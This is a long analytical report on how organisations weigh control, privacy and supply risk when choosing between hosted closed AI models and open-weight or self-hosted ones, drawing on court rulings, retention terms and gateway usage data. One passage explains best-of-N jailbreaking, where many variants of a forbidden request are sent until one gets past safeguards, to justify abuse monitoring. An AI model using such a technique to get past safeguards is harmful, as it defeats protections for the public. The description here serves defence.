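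On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the department on a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a 2018 procurement law. The ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department had ordered the removal in March and allowed 180 days for it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). After the ruling, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse wrote that they probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

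The courts also assessed the risk differently. By the time of the California ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department installed it. The company could not see how the military used the model, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The majority in Washington accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. Since Anthropic can't alter an installed copy, such a change would have to come in a later version. A customer can test a new version before installing it, but may have no alternative if that version fails.

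Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a buyer faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable, and any organisation that relies on a model for essential work should read its supplier's usage policy. But this supplier's two exclusions were in writing, so a buyer could plan for them. The department knew of them when it signed, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier.

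Most customers are more likely to run into accidental limits. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. A small laboratory with the same problem would have less influence and might have to look for another model.

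### Open weights and the supply of new versions

A downloaded open-weight model would have kept running through all these events, but its developer can stop publishing new versions, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has the most influence over their supply. In October 2026 it drafted export controls that could restrict future releases. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In July, Hürriyet Daily News had quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, predicting that China would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either.

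If Chinese releases stopped, customers would lose little at first, because they could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro until an open-weight model from elsewhere, such as a successor to Amazon's Ergo, overtook it. The longer that took, the more they would lose from the ban.

American proposals differ in whether they would restrict publishing weights or using them. Export controls normally don't cover published information. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later withdrew, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in the same month to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it illegal to download a Chinese model. Such a ban would threaten a self-hosting company more directly than any Chinese restriction on new releases, because the company might no longer be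 allowed to use or update the copy it already has.

People who favour restricting open-weight models worry that a dangerous one cannot be recalled once it is released. The June order makes their case more pressing, because barring foreigners from a hosted model makes little sense if anyone is allowed to download an equally capable one. By December such a model was close to being available. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the model the order had covered, although open-weight models lag further behind in cyber skills than in general ability.

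Opponents answer that a national ban mostly hurts the country that imposes it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release more open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who points out that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as the limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, generally failed. The comparison is imperfect, because a small team can write encryption software but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. A government can watch those companies much more easily, so controls could work on future releases,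 though not on existing copies.

An organisation can protect itself against a halt in releases without buying a server. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on an ordinary hard drive, so an organisation can store them, test the model on a rented machine, and rent processors again if its hosted model disappears. It should arrange that capacity in advance, because after a large withdrawal many other customers would be looking for the same processors.

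## Getting control without giving up the strongest models

A stored copy of an open-weight model is a useful fallback for an organisation that can work with a weaker model. An organisation that wants the strongest models has to get control from the companies that sell them, and those companies can change their terms with each new model. Anthropic changed its terms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

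According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who used the model through Amazon Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS. The terms AWS published in June confirm that Fable 5 would run only under a setting that shared data with the model's maker. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the 30-day rule applied from 9 June on every platform that offered the model.

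### The reason for the rule and who it shut out

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot connect the attempts, but one with access to a month of traffic may detect the pattern. Anthropic said that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

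The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention. It made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. These organisations could turn retention on in one workspace, a separate area of their account, and leave it off in the others. But a law firm that had promised clients that no outside company would store their documents could not use Fable 5 on those documents in any workspace. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with retention.

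Microsoft was one of the companies that held back. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. Its subsidiary GitHub had started offering the model to customers the day before.

### Whether newer models have weaker privacy terms

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos) that require at least 30 days' data retention by default. Eligible customers can still have zero retention on older Claude models. Anthropic adds a model to the list when it is substantially more capable and would be more dangerous if misused, so the rule will probably apply to its next leading model too.

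AWS's general promises also changed. In April 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS did not store inputs or outputs on Bedrock, and no human reviewed them. By November, its rules varied by model.

| Model on Amazon Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect abuse | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Nothing | Nobody |
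| OpenAI's other models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable 5 and its successors | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and AWS staff if a classifier flags it |

On Bedrock, the retention terms for OpenAI's models depend on whether their weights are open or closed, regardless of the models' age. When customers buy directly from OpenAI, it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention by giving written notice, even after approving the customer for it. OpenAI may then keep the content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot normally read. If it thinks this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

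An organisation that approved a supplier's terms in 2025 therefore can't assume that they cover the model it wants in 2026.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the supplier's machines hold the text in memory while the model processes it, return the answer and keep no copy. If a hospital sends 1,000 letters a day, an intruder who spends a day in the supplier's systems could take about 31,000 letters under 30-day retention, but only that day's 1,000 under zero retention.

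The arrangement gives control only over data. The supplier still chooses the version, applies its own safeguards and can withdraw the model. The supplier also keeps some information. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers and can store content when it needs to do so to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

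Customers who choose zero retention mainly lose features, because it doesn't cover anything that relies on stored data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes uploaded files, running code on Anthropic's servers, most hosted agents and batch processing, in which a customer submits a large job and collects the results later. OpenAI also excludes fine-tuning. Suppliers typically discount batch jobs by 50%, so a customer with a $750,000 yearly bill that could have run half its work in batches gives up $187,500 a year in savings.

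Customers also have to make sure they don't use excluded features. Anthropic warns them not to rely on its system to block these features, and any data the features handle falls outside the arrangement. A programmer who turns on code execution can create stored copies without seeing an error message. The newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code by default, so a search can also create stored copies unless somebody changes the setting.

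American health organisations have another option, which Anthropic calls HIPAA readiness after the country's health privacy law. Anthropic may store patient data, but it commits to encryption, access controls and audit logs, and its system rejects requests for most of the features the arrangement excludes. An eligible clinic can accept the standard contract online, so it doesn't need the bargaining power of a large hospital group.

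### A private cloud account

Renting a model through a cloud account can keep data from the model's maker, but only if the maker agrees. Anthropic did not agree for Fable 5 in June. Since then, AWS has stopped supporting any data sharing with model makers and reviews flagged traffic itself. This restores the separation customers had with earlier models, but they no longer have the promise that nobody stores or reads their text.

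Account administrators can forbid every retention setting except zero across the organisation, which makes the Fable models unavailable to everyone in it. They can also choose the region that processes the data. But if they let AWS pass requests to other regions, AWS stores any retained text in the region that handled the request, which may not be the one the legal department approved.

Continued access, versions and permitted uses stay with the two suppliers.

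### Customer-held storage and keys

In August 2026, OpenAI offered Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor traffic across many requests without keeping the text itself (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic announced a similar product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, 13 days later. It had designed the product with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group that includes the largest American banks.

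Anthropic's version stores a record of each prompt and answer in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. An automated system checks a rolling window of these records for patterns such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber weapons. When it finds one, it writes a report that contains neither prompts nor answers, and the customer's security team investigates. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that no staff at Anthropic or the cloud companies can read the conversations. On Bedrock and on Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring. The product entered public beta in November.

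If the customer holds the key, nobody can read the stored records without the customer's permission, and the customer can make them unreadable by withdrawing the key. Prompts are still readable on the machine that runs the model.

Both products alert the customer, which helps when a thief is using an employee's password but achieves very little when the customer is the attacker, unless the supplier also learns of the problem. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share the underlying text. Anthropic says its alerts go directly to the customer. It still applies its instant filters to all traffic, and it offers the product only to organisations it considers eligible. This restriction should exclude many bad customers but may also exclude honest ones that Anthropic knows little about.

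Both companies call this zero data retention, but the records still exist. In the hospital example, weeks of letters would be stored in the hospital's own cloud account. The hospital would control them but would also have to protect them, because one wrong setting could expose them.

Anthropic charges nothing for the product, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage, which should cost little. A customer that uses 250 billion tokens a year produces about a terabyte of text, so a 30-day window holds roughly 82 gigabytes. At typical cloud prices, this costs about $2 a month to store, or about $220 a month if the monitoring system copies the whole window out of the account every day.

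The loss of features may be a bigger drawback. Customers who use their own key with the Fable models cannot use batch processing or structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format such as a database record. A hospital that extracts diagnoses from letters would need its own software to check and repair the format.

Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary zero retention. On Bedrock this exception ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS plans to let these customers use their own storage and keys for those records. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception earlier, for example in response to misuse.

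These products weaken the original case for the 30-day rule. Anthropic had a good argument that monitoring needs records covering many requests, but a weaker one for holding those records itself. It dropped the requirement that it hold them for eligible customers 12 weeks after imposing it.

### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in memory as well, under a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

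Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it has loaded. The software sends the prompt only if that program matches the one the customer has approved. This check, called remote attestation, lets the customer verify part of what they would otherwise have to take on trust from a contract.

The main benefit is control over data, but attestation can also give some control over versions. If the signed statement covers the weights, the supplier cannot swap the model unnoticed, though it can still stop offering the old one. The customer has to trust the chipmaker and the approved program, which could record prompts if it is badly written.

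The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a dishonest data-centre worker is a more likely threat than a remote hacker. Confidential computing also usually slows a large model by a few per cent, and someone has to check and approve each new software release.

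The same technology can protect the supplier from the customer. A company that puts its model's weights on a customer's machine risks having its most valuable asset copied, and encrypted memory makes copying much harder. Google uses this protection when it installs its Gemini models in customers' own data centres.

### Sovereign clouds run by local firms

In a sovereign cloud of this kind, a local company owns the data centre, employs the staff and runs software licensed from a large American cloud company. In France, S3NS, owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. The local operator can check updates before installing them and can keep the service running, at least for a while, if the American company stops sending them.

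This gives the customer stronger control over data, because the operator is less exposed to orders from American authorities than an American company running its own data centre. It also gives some control over continued access. But a closed model is available there only if its maker agrees to supply it, and the maker still controls new versions and writes the usage policy. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced such a service for Germany's public sector. It was due to start in 2026 on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, using Microsoft's technology.

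Some suppliers use the word "sovereign" for clouds they own themselves. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has European staff and separate infrastructure but an American parent, so more of the legal risk remains.

Data residency is a cheaper and weaker product. OpenAI adds 10% to the price of models released since 5 March 2026 when customers choose a region, which comes to $75,000 on a $750,000 bill. It offers ten regions, but runs models locally only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. In the other regions, including India, Japan and Canada, it only stores data locally. An Indian hospital could therefore pay the surcharge and still have its patients' letters processed abroad.

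Local operators rarely publish comparable prices. They spread the cost of a separate data centre and staff over fewer customers, and they may get new models late, so customers can end up paying more for a less capable model.

### Air-gapped installations

A few customers get a copy of a closed model's weights on machines with no outside connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, is the best-known case. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI was to work with Microsoft to install its o1 model or a successor on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network and announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running there (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine.

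An installation like this gives the customer control over its data, the installed version and continued access to that version. The supplier still decides whether there will be another version, and it can set contractual limits on use that it has no technical means to enforce. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was over such limits.

The copy also becomes outdated. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced o3, so the laboratory was already a generation behind an ordinary office with a ChatGPT subscription. That month OpenAI had also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which any organisation with suitable hardware could install without an agreement. By then, special access was probably worth less than it had seemed in January.

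Suppliers generally negotiate the price of these installations case by case. The customer has the usual costs of self-hosting and also needs maintenance staff with security clearance. Google now sells Gemini for air-gapped data centres as a standard product, so buyers do not need a special agreement like the one at Los Alamos.

### How private options change the calculation

In the earlier invented example, the two models broke even when a leak would cost $70 million. Suppose customer-held storage and keys cut the hosted model's yearly chance of a serious leak from 2% to 1%. The contained model's chance is 0.5%, so choosing it now lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, and the break-even leak cost rises to $210 million. An organisation that would lose $100 million in a leak should now rent the stronger model, whereas before it should have run the weaker, contained one.

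Nobody has published a measurement of how much these products reduce leaks, so the halving is only an assumption. But even a modest reduction would matter, because the price is so low. In the earlier example with 250 billion tokens, self-hosting cost $1.8 million a year more than renting, while storing the monitoring records for the same volume costs less than $3,000.

The products do little about interruptions. A bank that held all the logs and keys would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June. Private terms therefore do much more to make a hosted model attractive to an organisation that worries about leaks than to one that worries about losing access.

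### Six organisations compared

| Organisation | Model and arrangement | Reason | What it gave up | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | OpenAI o3 on a classified supercomputer | Secret weapons research | The newest version | None |
| US Department of Defense | Claude Gov, installed on its own systems | National security work | Two uses that the contract excluded | None; it ordered Claude's removal in March 2026 |
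| Wells Fargo | Anthropic's newest models, with logs and keys held by the bank | Duties to customers and regulators | Some features, and the work of guarding the logs | None |
| Microsoft | Limited staff use of Fable 5 in June 2026 | Confidential and customer data | Wider use of the strongest model during a legal review | None |
| University Hospital Bonn | DeepSeek-R1 on its own server | Patient data | The strongest models, in exchange for full control | Median ratings of 9.5 out of 10 for translations and 6 for conclusions |
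| Lausanne University Hospital | Tests of six small models on its own server | Regulation ruled out outside services | Much of the quality of the summaries, probably | A best summary score of 0.169 out of 1 |

Wells Fargo's entry is based on a statement by Munish Kumar Sharma, whom Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies as the bank's head of security. He made the statement in September, before the product was generally available, and Anthropic used it in its own announcement. It is good evidence that the bank got the terms it wanted, but it doesn't show how well the model works there.

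Of the organisations in the table, only the two hospitals published measurements, and both had chosen weaker models. The organisations that obtained strong models have not shown what the extra capability was worth, so a buyer cannot use their experience to estimate V × q, the value of the work that a model does well.

Los Alamos got a strong model despite having some of the strictest secrecy rules in the world, while Lausanne's rules limited it to testing small models, so strictness doesn't explain who gets a strong model. Los Alamos had more to offer a supplier. It had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing its models' reasoning, and it had a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia superchips on a heavily guarded site, where OpenAI could leave its weights with less fear of theft. The Bonn hospital had eight graphics processors. Even if OpenAI had wanted to help, it would have had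 little reason to trust hundreds of hospitals with copies of its best model.

The banks needed less from their supplier because they wanted custody of their logs, not the model weights. They also bargained together. Anthropic says its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. With that many large customers objecting, and OpenAI already promising an alternative, the 30-day rule had become hard for Anthropic to keep.

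Smaller organisations can benefit from this bargaining when a supplier turns the result into a standard product. A regional bank that Anthropic considers eligible can get the storage arrangement Wells Fargo helped to design, at no extra charge from Anthropic. Large organisations keep their advantage when they need something suppliers don't sell as standard, such as a copy of the weights or an exemption from a usage policy. But even the Department of Defense failed to get Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions.

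Bonn ran its pilot in July 2025, more than a year before customer-held storage became available for these models, so its choice is poor evidence that hospitals would reject that option today. Boston Children's Hospital, which is moving towards a hosted product while keeping its internal tool, may be a better guide to what hospitals will do now.

In Sandia Lab News, project leader Siva Rajamanickam explains that commercial models often answer questions about the nuclear laboratories' work poorly because the specialised data is not available outside the laboratories. Access to a strong model can't solve this problem, so Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have trained a shared prototype of their own. Each laboratory trains the model on its own machines and passes on only the resulting weights, so its documents stay where they are. A model trained this way may be much weaker than o3 in general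 and still be more useful for questions whose answers appear only in classified files.

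## What organisations buy, and whether they are buying control

Six organisations are too few to show what buyers in general do. Gateways such as Vercel's provide larger samples because they record which models their customers use. If organisations valued control highly, open-weight models should have had a larger share of the market than their quality and price alone would explain. In 2025 their share was smaller than quality and price would explain. Their share of tokens rose very quickly in 2026, but most of the rise seems to have come from demand for low prices.

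### What buyers chose in 2025

Nagle and Yue analysed purchases through the gateway OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market for language model use. Closed models, whose makers do not publish the weights, accounted on average for 80% of monthly tokens and over 95% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much per token as open models. They scored only about 10% higher on the main benchmarks, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

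Nagle and Yue then simulated moving OpenRouter's customers from closed models to open ones wherever the open model was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. The customers would have saved $104–146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of what they spent on OpenRouter, depending on how the simulation matched the models.

They applied these savings rates to three estimates of the whole market's size. The smallest, $35.1 billion, was based on survey data from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The others were $42.7 billion, based on Google's published token volumes, and $60.4 billion, based on OpenAI's estimated API revenue. Applying the lowest rate to the smallest market gives savings of $20.1 billion, and applying the highest rate to the largest gives $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure, $24.8 billion, comes from applying a middle rate of about 70% to the Menlo estimate.

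The total depends heavily on market size. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, a mid-2025 Menlo press release carried by National Law Review, puts spending at $8.4 billion, and 70% of that would be only $5.9 billion. The two Menlo figures probably cover different kinds of spending. The savings rate on OpenRouter is more reliable than the total, though it describes a small and unusual part of the market.

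Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have paid more for worse-scoring models because switching was costly, they trusted a brand, they were reluctant to use foreign models or they didn't know about the alternatives. The data could not separate these reasons, so the purchases alone don't show whether customers cared about control. A company that avoids a Chinese model because it fears for its data cares about control, even if it buys a closed American model instead, while a company that has never heard of the Chinese model makes the same purchase for a reason unrelated to control.

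Some customers may have been right to judge open models worse for their needs. Open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, so an open model that scores higher on a public benchmark may still do worse on a customer's own work. In that case, customers could not have saved the full $24.8 billion.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the same gateway, written by employees of its owner, OpenRouter, and of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Open models averaged about 27% of weekly tokens, split almost equally between models from Chinese developers and those from everyone else. Their combined share reached about a third by late 2025, and the study described roughly 30% as the equilibrium.

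It also found that models priced 10% lower got only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would get 3–5% more use. Customers may have hardly cared about price, but the same weak relationship could appear if they cared about both price and quality, because the comparison is between different models and expensive models are usually better.

Menlo's survey found a similar pattern among larger companies. Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, while among the open-weight families Llama had 9% and DeepSeek 1%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it had an interest in Anthropic ranking first. The small share for open-weight models is more credible, because OpenRouter's records also show that closed models dominated.

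### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

Vercel publishes monthly figures from its own gateway. The first report, *AI Gateway production index*, used seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. It recommended planning for many models from several providers, which is sensible advice but also gives readers a reason to buy a gateway like Vercel's.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
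|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures are from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), which calculates that closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token as open-weight models that month. On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% for the first time.

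OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, shows the same change. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, so the supposed equilibrium of 30% lasted less than a year. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, down from over 95% in Nagle and Yue's data. Part of the gap that puzzled Nagle and Yue may therefore have existed because customers took time to notice and test cheaper models.

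Some accounts of the rise use a single-day figure for August instead of the monthly average. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced that open-weight models had reached a record 62% of tokens on 22 August, and Constellation Research compared this with 28.4% on 24 June. The daily and monthly figures appear to use the same method, since the June reading is within a point of that month's 29% and a record day of 62% is consistent with an August average of 56%. But comparing the record with July's average of 36% exaggerates the trend. The monthly average rose by 20 percentage points from July to August, which is still a large increase.

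### What the shares count

Vercel counts open-weight use in two ways. Its monthly shares of tokens and spending include only four developers that serve their own models through the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They exclude requests for Kimi K3 on another company's machines and requests for Alibaba's Qwen, so the real open-weight share was higher than the monthly reports show. Its share of customers includes every open-weight model, whoever hosts it, and by that measure about one enterprise customer in eight was running an open-weight model in production in June.

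The rule for monthly shares makes it hard to read them as demand for control. Under this rule, every token in the open-weight share went to the model's own maker, and all four makers are Chinese companies. Customers therefore had no more control over their data than if they had sent the text to OpenAI or Anthropic. They did gain some security of supply, but such a purchase would not help a European hospital worried about foreign access to its letters.

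Token shares also give the most weight to customers whose software sends the most text to models. By November, automated agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but 21% of requests. An agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person.

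Suppose ten companies each send a million tokens a day to closed models, and one of them then starts an agent that sends 20 million tokens a day to DeepSeek. The open-weight share of tokens rises from zero to 67%, although all ten companies still use closed models as much as before.

Spending shares are a better guide to what customers value, but Vercel's figures ignore negotiated discounts because it prices every request at the developer's published list price. If large customers get bigger discounts on closed models than on open ones, Vercel overstates closed models' share of spending.

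Neither gateway's data includes customers who buy directly from a model's maker. The investor Tunguz makes this point about OpenRouter's rankings, which leave out traffic on the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies that like to compare models have more reason to use a gateway than companies with one large contract, so gateway data probably overstates how readily organisations in general move to open-weight models.

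The software company Databricks runs a gateway aimed at large companies and tracks use by thousands of enterprises, but its comparison of open-weight and closed models covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. The comparison excludes customers' use of the gateway to reach models hosted by their makers. Databricks sells access to both kinds of model, so it has more reason to encourage customers to use several models than to favour either kind.

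Companies use Ramp's platform to pay their suppliers, so Ramp can see payments to both model makers and independent hosts. In August, Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' purchases, but that there was at least a minor shift towards open-weight models. That same month, open-weight models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Both can be true because cheap models can process a lot of text for little money.

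### Whether buyers wanted lower prices or control

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the success of open models to lower costs, smaller performance gaps and a desire for greater control, among other things. The organisation promotes open-source software, so it would naturally welcome control as a reason. The purchasing data supports cost and performance much more strongly.

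DeepSeek's growth is the clearest example. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, and the change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants. Google had built its lead there with Gemini Flash, which was already cheap, so many of these customers were switching to an even cheaper model.

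Customers also moved to cheap closed models. In July, 85% of the volume OpenAI added on the gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Moving from one closed OpenAI model to another doesn't give a customer more control. Across the whole gateway, the average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, and Vercel found that customers' choice of models caused the entire fall. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August.

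Ramp's customers economised too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

The spread of agents probably made buyers more sensitive to price. Someone who asks a few questions a day will hardly notice the price of tokens, but an agent that rereads a large file a hundred times can run up a substantial bill. In early January, agent use on OpenRouter cost more per million tokens than human use, $1.00 against $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agent use cost $0.12 and human use cost $0.41. Some of that difference comes from discounts on repeated input.

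Between early January and late November, the average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% and paid use grew 52-fold. If customers responded to price as weakly as the relationship in the 2025 study suggests, that fall would have raised use by only 9–13%. Agents would have increased use even at constant prices, so the 52-fold growth doesn't measure the response to price either. But it is a good reason not to conclude from the 2025 study that price is unimportant.

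Some customers paid more to get a more capable open-weight model. More than 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers who wanted only the lowest price would have stayed with DeepSeek. The newer models were still much cheaper than the leading closed ones, with GLM 5.2 at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

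Closed models kept most of the spending on work that involves confidential material, such as a company's own code or its internal administration, even though control over data should matter most there. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, on back-office agents and on tools that build applications. In July it received more than 80% of spending on coding agents, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens.

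Vercel says customers pay more per token where mistakes are expensive. This agrees with the formula for comparing models, in which a large loss from errors can outweigh a lower risk of a leak. It also fits the data for June, when back-office agents accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. It doesn't fit the data for April, when back-office work accounted for 15% of tokens and only 6% of spending, though Vercel gave the same explanation that month. Companies that care most about secrecy may never send their confidential work through a gateway, so the gateway's customers are probably less worried about secrecy than the average company.

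Gateway customers also show little interest in keeping one version of a model. Three in five teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between the two months. Vercel found that models now have a half-life of six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month, although the older versions remained available. A hospital that has to recheck its tools with every new version could not switch models nearly as fast.

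### Trust in hosts

Using an open-weight model through an outside host can even reduce an organisation's control over its data. In November 2026, security researchers published results from a test using canary tokens, which are planted data that raise an alarm if somebody uses them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the researchers found that some hosts had suffered data compromises or showed signs of breaking their own data policies. There was no sign of a break-in at OpenRouter itself.

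OpenRouter dropped three hosts and notified the customers who might have been affected. It also removed 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host) from the list that qualified for zero data retention, some only as a precaution. Customers who had chosen a flagged host for its privacy terms had relied on a promise they couldn't check.

This makes one of Nagle and Yue's possible reasons more convincing. A company that paid six times as much for a closed model in 2025 may have trusted OpenAI or Google more than a small, unfamiliar host. It would then have been paying for control over its data, but this would appear in the figures as a preference for closed models.

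Customised models provide better evidence that some buyers want control. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, has said publicly that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. Fireworks also reports serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, compared with OpenRouter's average of about 36 trillion a day in the last full week of November. Nagle and Yue excluded customised models from their analysis.

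A customer can fine-tune some closed models too, but can't take the result to another host. With an open-weight model, it may be able to keep the customised weights and so control the model's version and behaviour. Many of these customers may just want good results from a small, cheap model, as with the software that extracts facts from radiology reports. They still send their data to Fireworks. The 95% figure is Fireworks' description of its own business, so it should be read with some caution.

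### Self-hosted use

None of these figures includes models that organisations run on their own machines. Requests from staff at the Bonn hospital, for example, never reach a gateway. A payment company might see the bill for the hospital's server without knowing what the server does.

Self-hosted use could therefore grow a great deal without changing any of the published shares. If 1,000 organisations each processed 500 billion tokens a year on their own machines, they would use 500 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what passed through OpenRouter in the year to November 2026. The gateways would not record this major move towards control.

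Even an accurate count of self-hosted tokens would understate the importance of self-hosting. A million discharge letters and their summaries take about 4.4 billion tokens. A programmer whose agents use 2 million tokens per working day uses about half a billion a year. Nine such programmers would use about as many tokens in a year as the letters and summaries, although a leak of the letters could do far more harm than a leak of the programmers' work.

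Download counts do not show how much organisations use a model or whether they run it themselves. A company's automatic tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while a hospital may download it once and use it for three years. Commercial hosts also download weights, so a download does not mean that anyone is keeping data on their own premises.

The gateway data is good evidence that customers who compare models have moved quickly to cheaper ones. It can't show what share of organisations have chosen control, because those that went furthest to get it have left the sample.

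### What firms say they want

In surveys, however, firms say they want control over their AI systems. Cloudian published one of these surveys, and it benefits if readers believe the result because it sells storage that organisations use in their own data centres. Companies also told a16z in early 2024 that control and customisation were bigger reasons than cost to use open models. But by mid-2025, Llama and DeepSeek together had only 10% of enterprise use, according to Menlo's figures.

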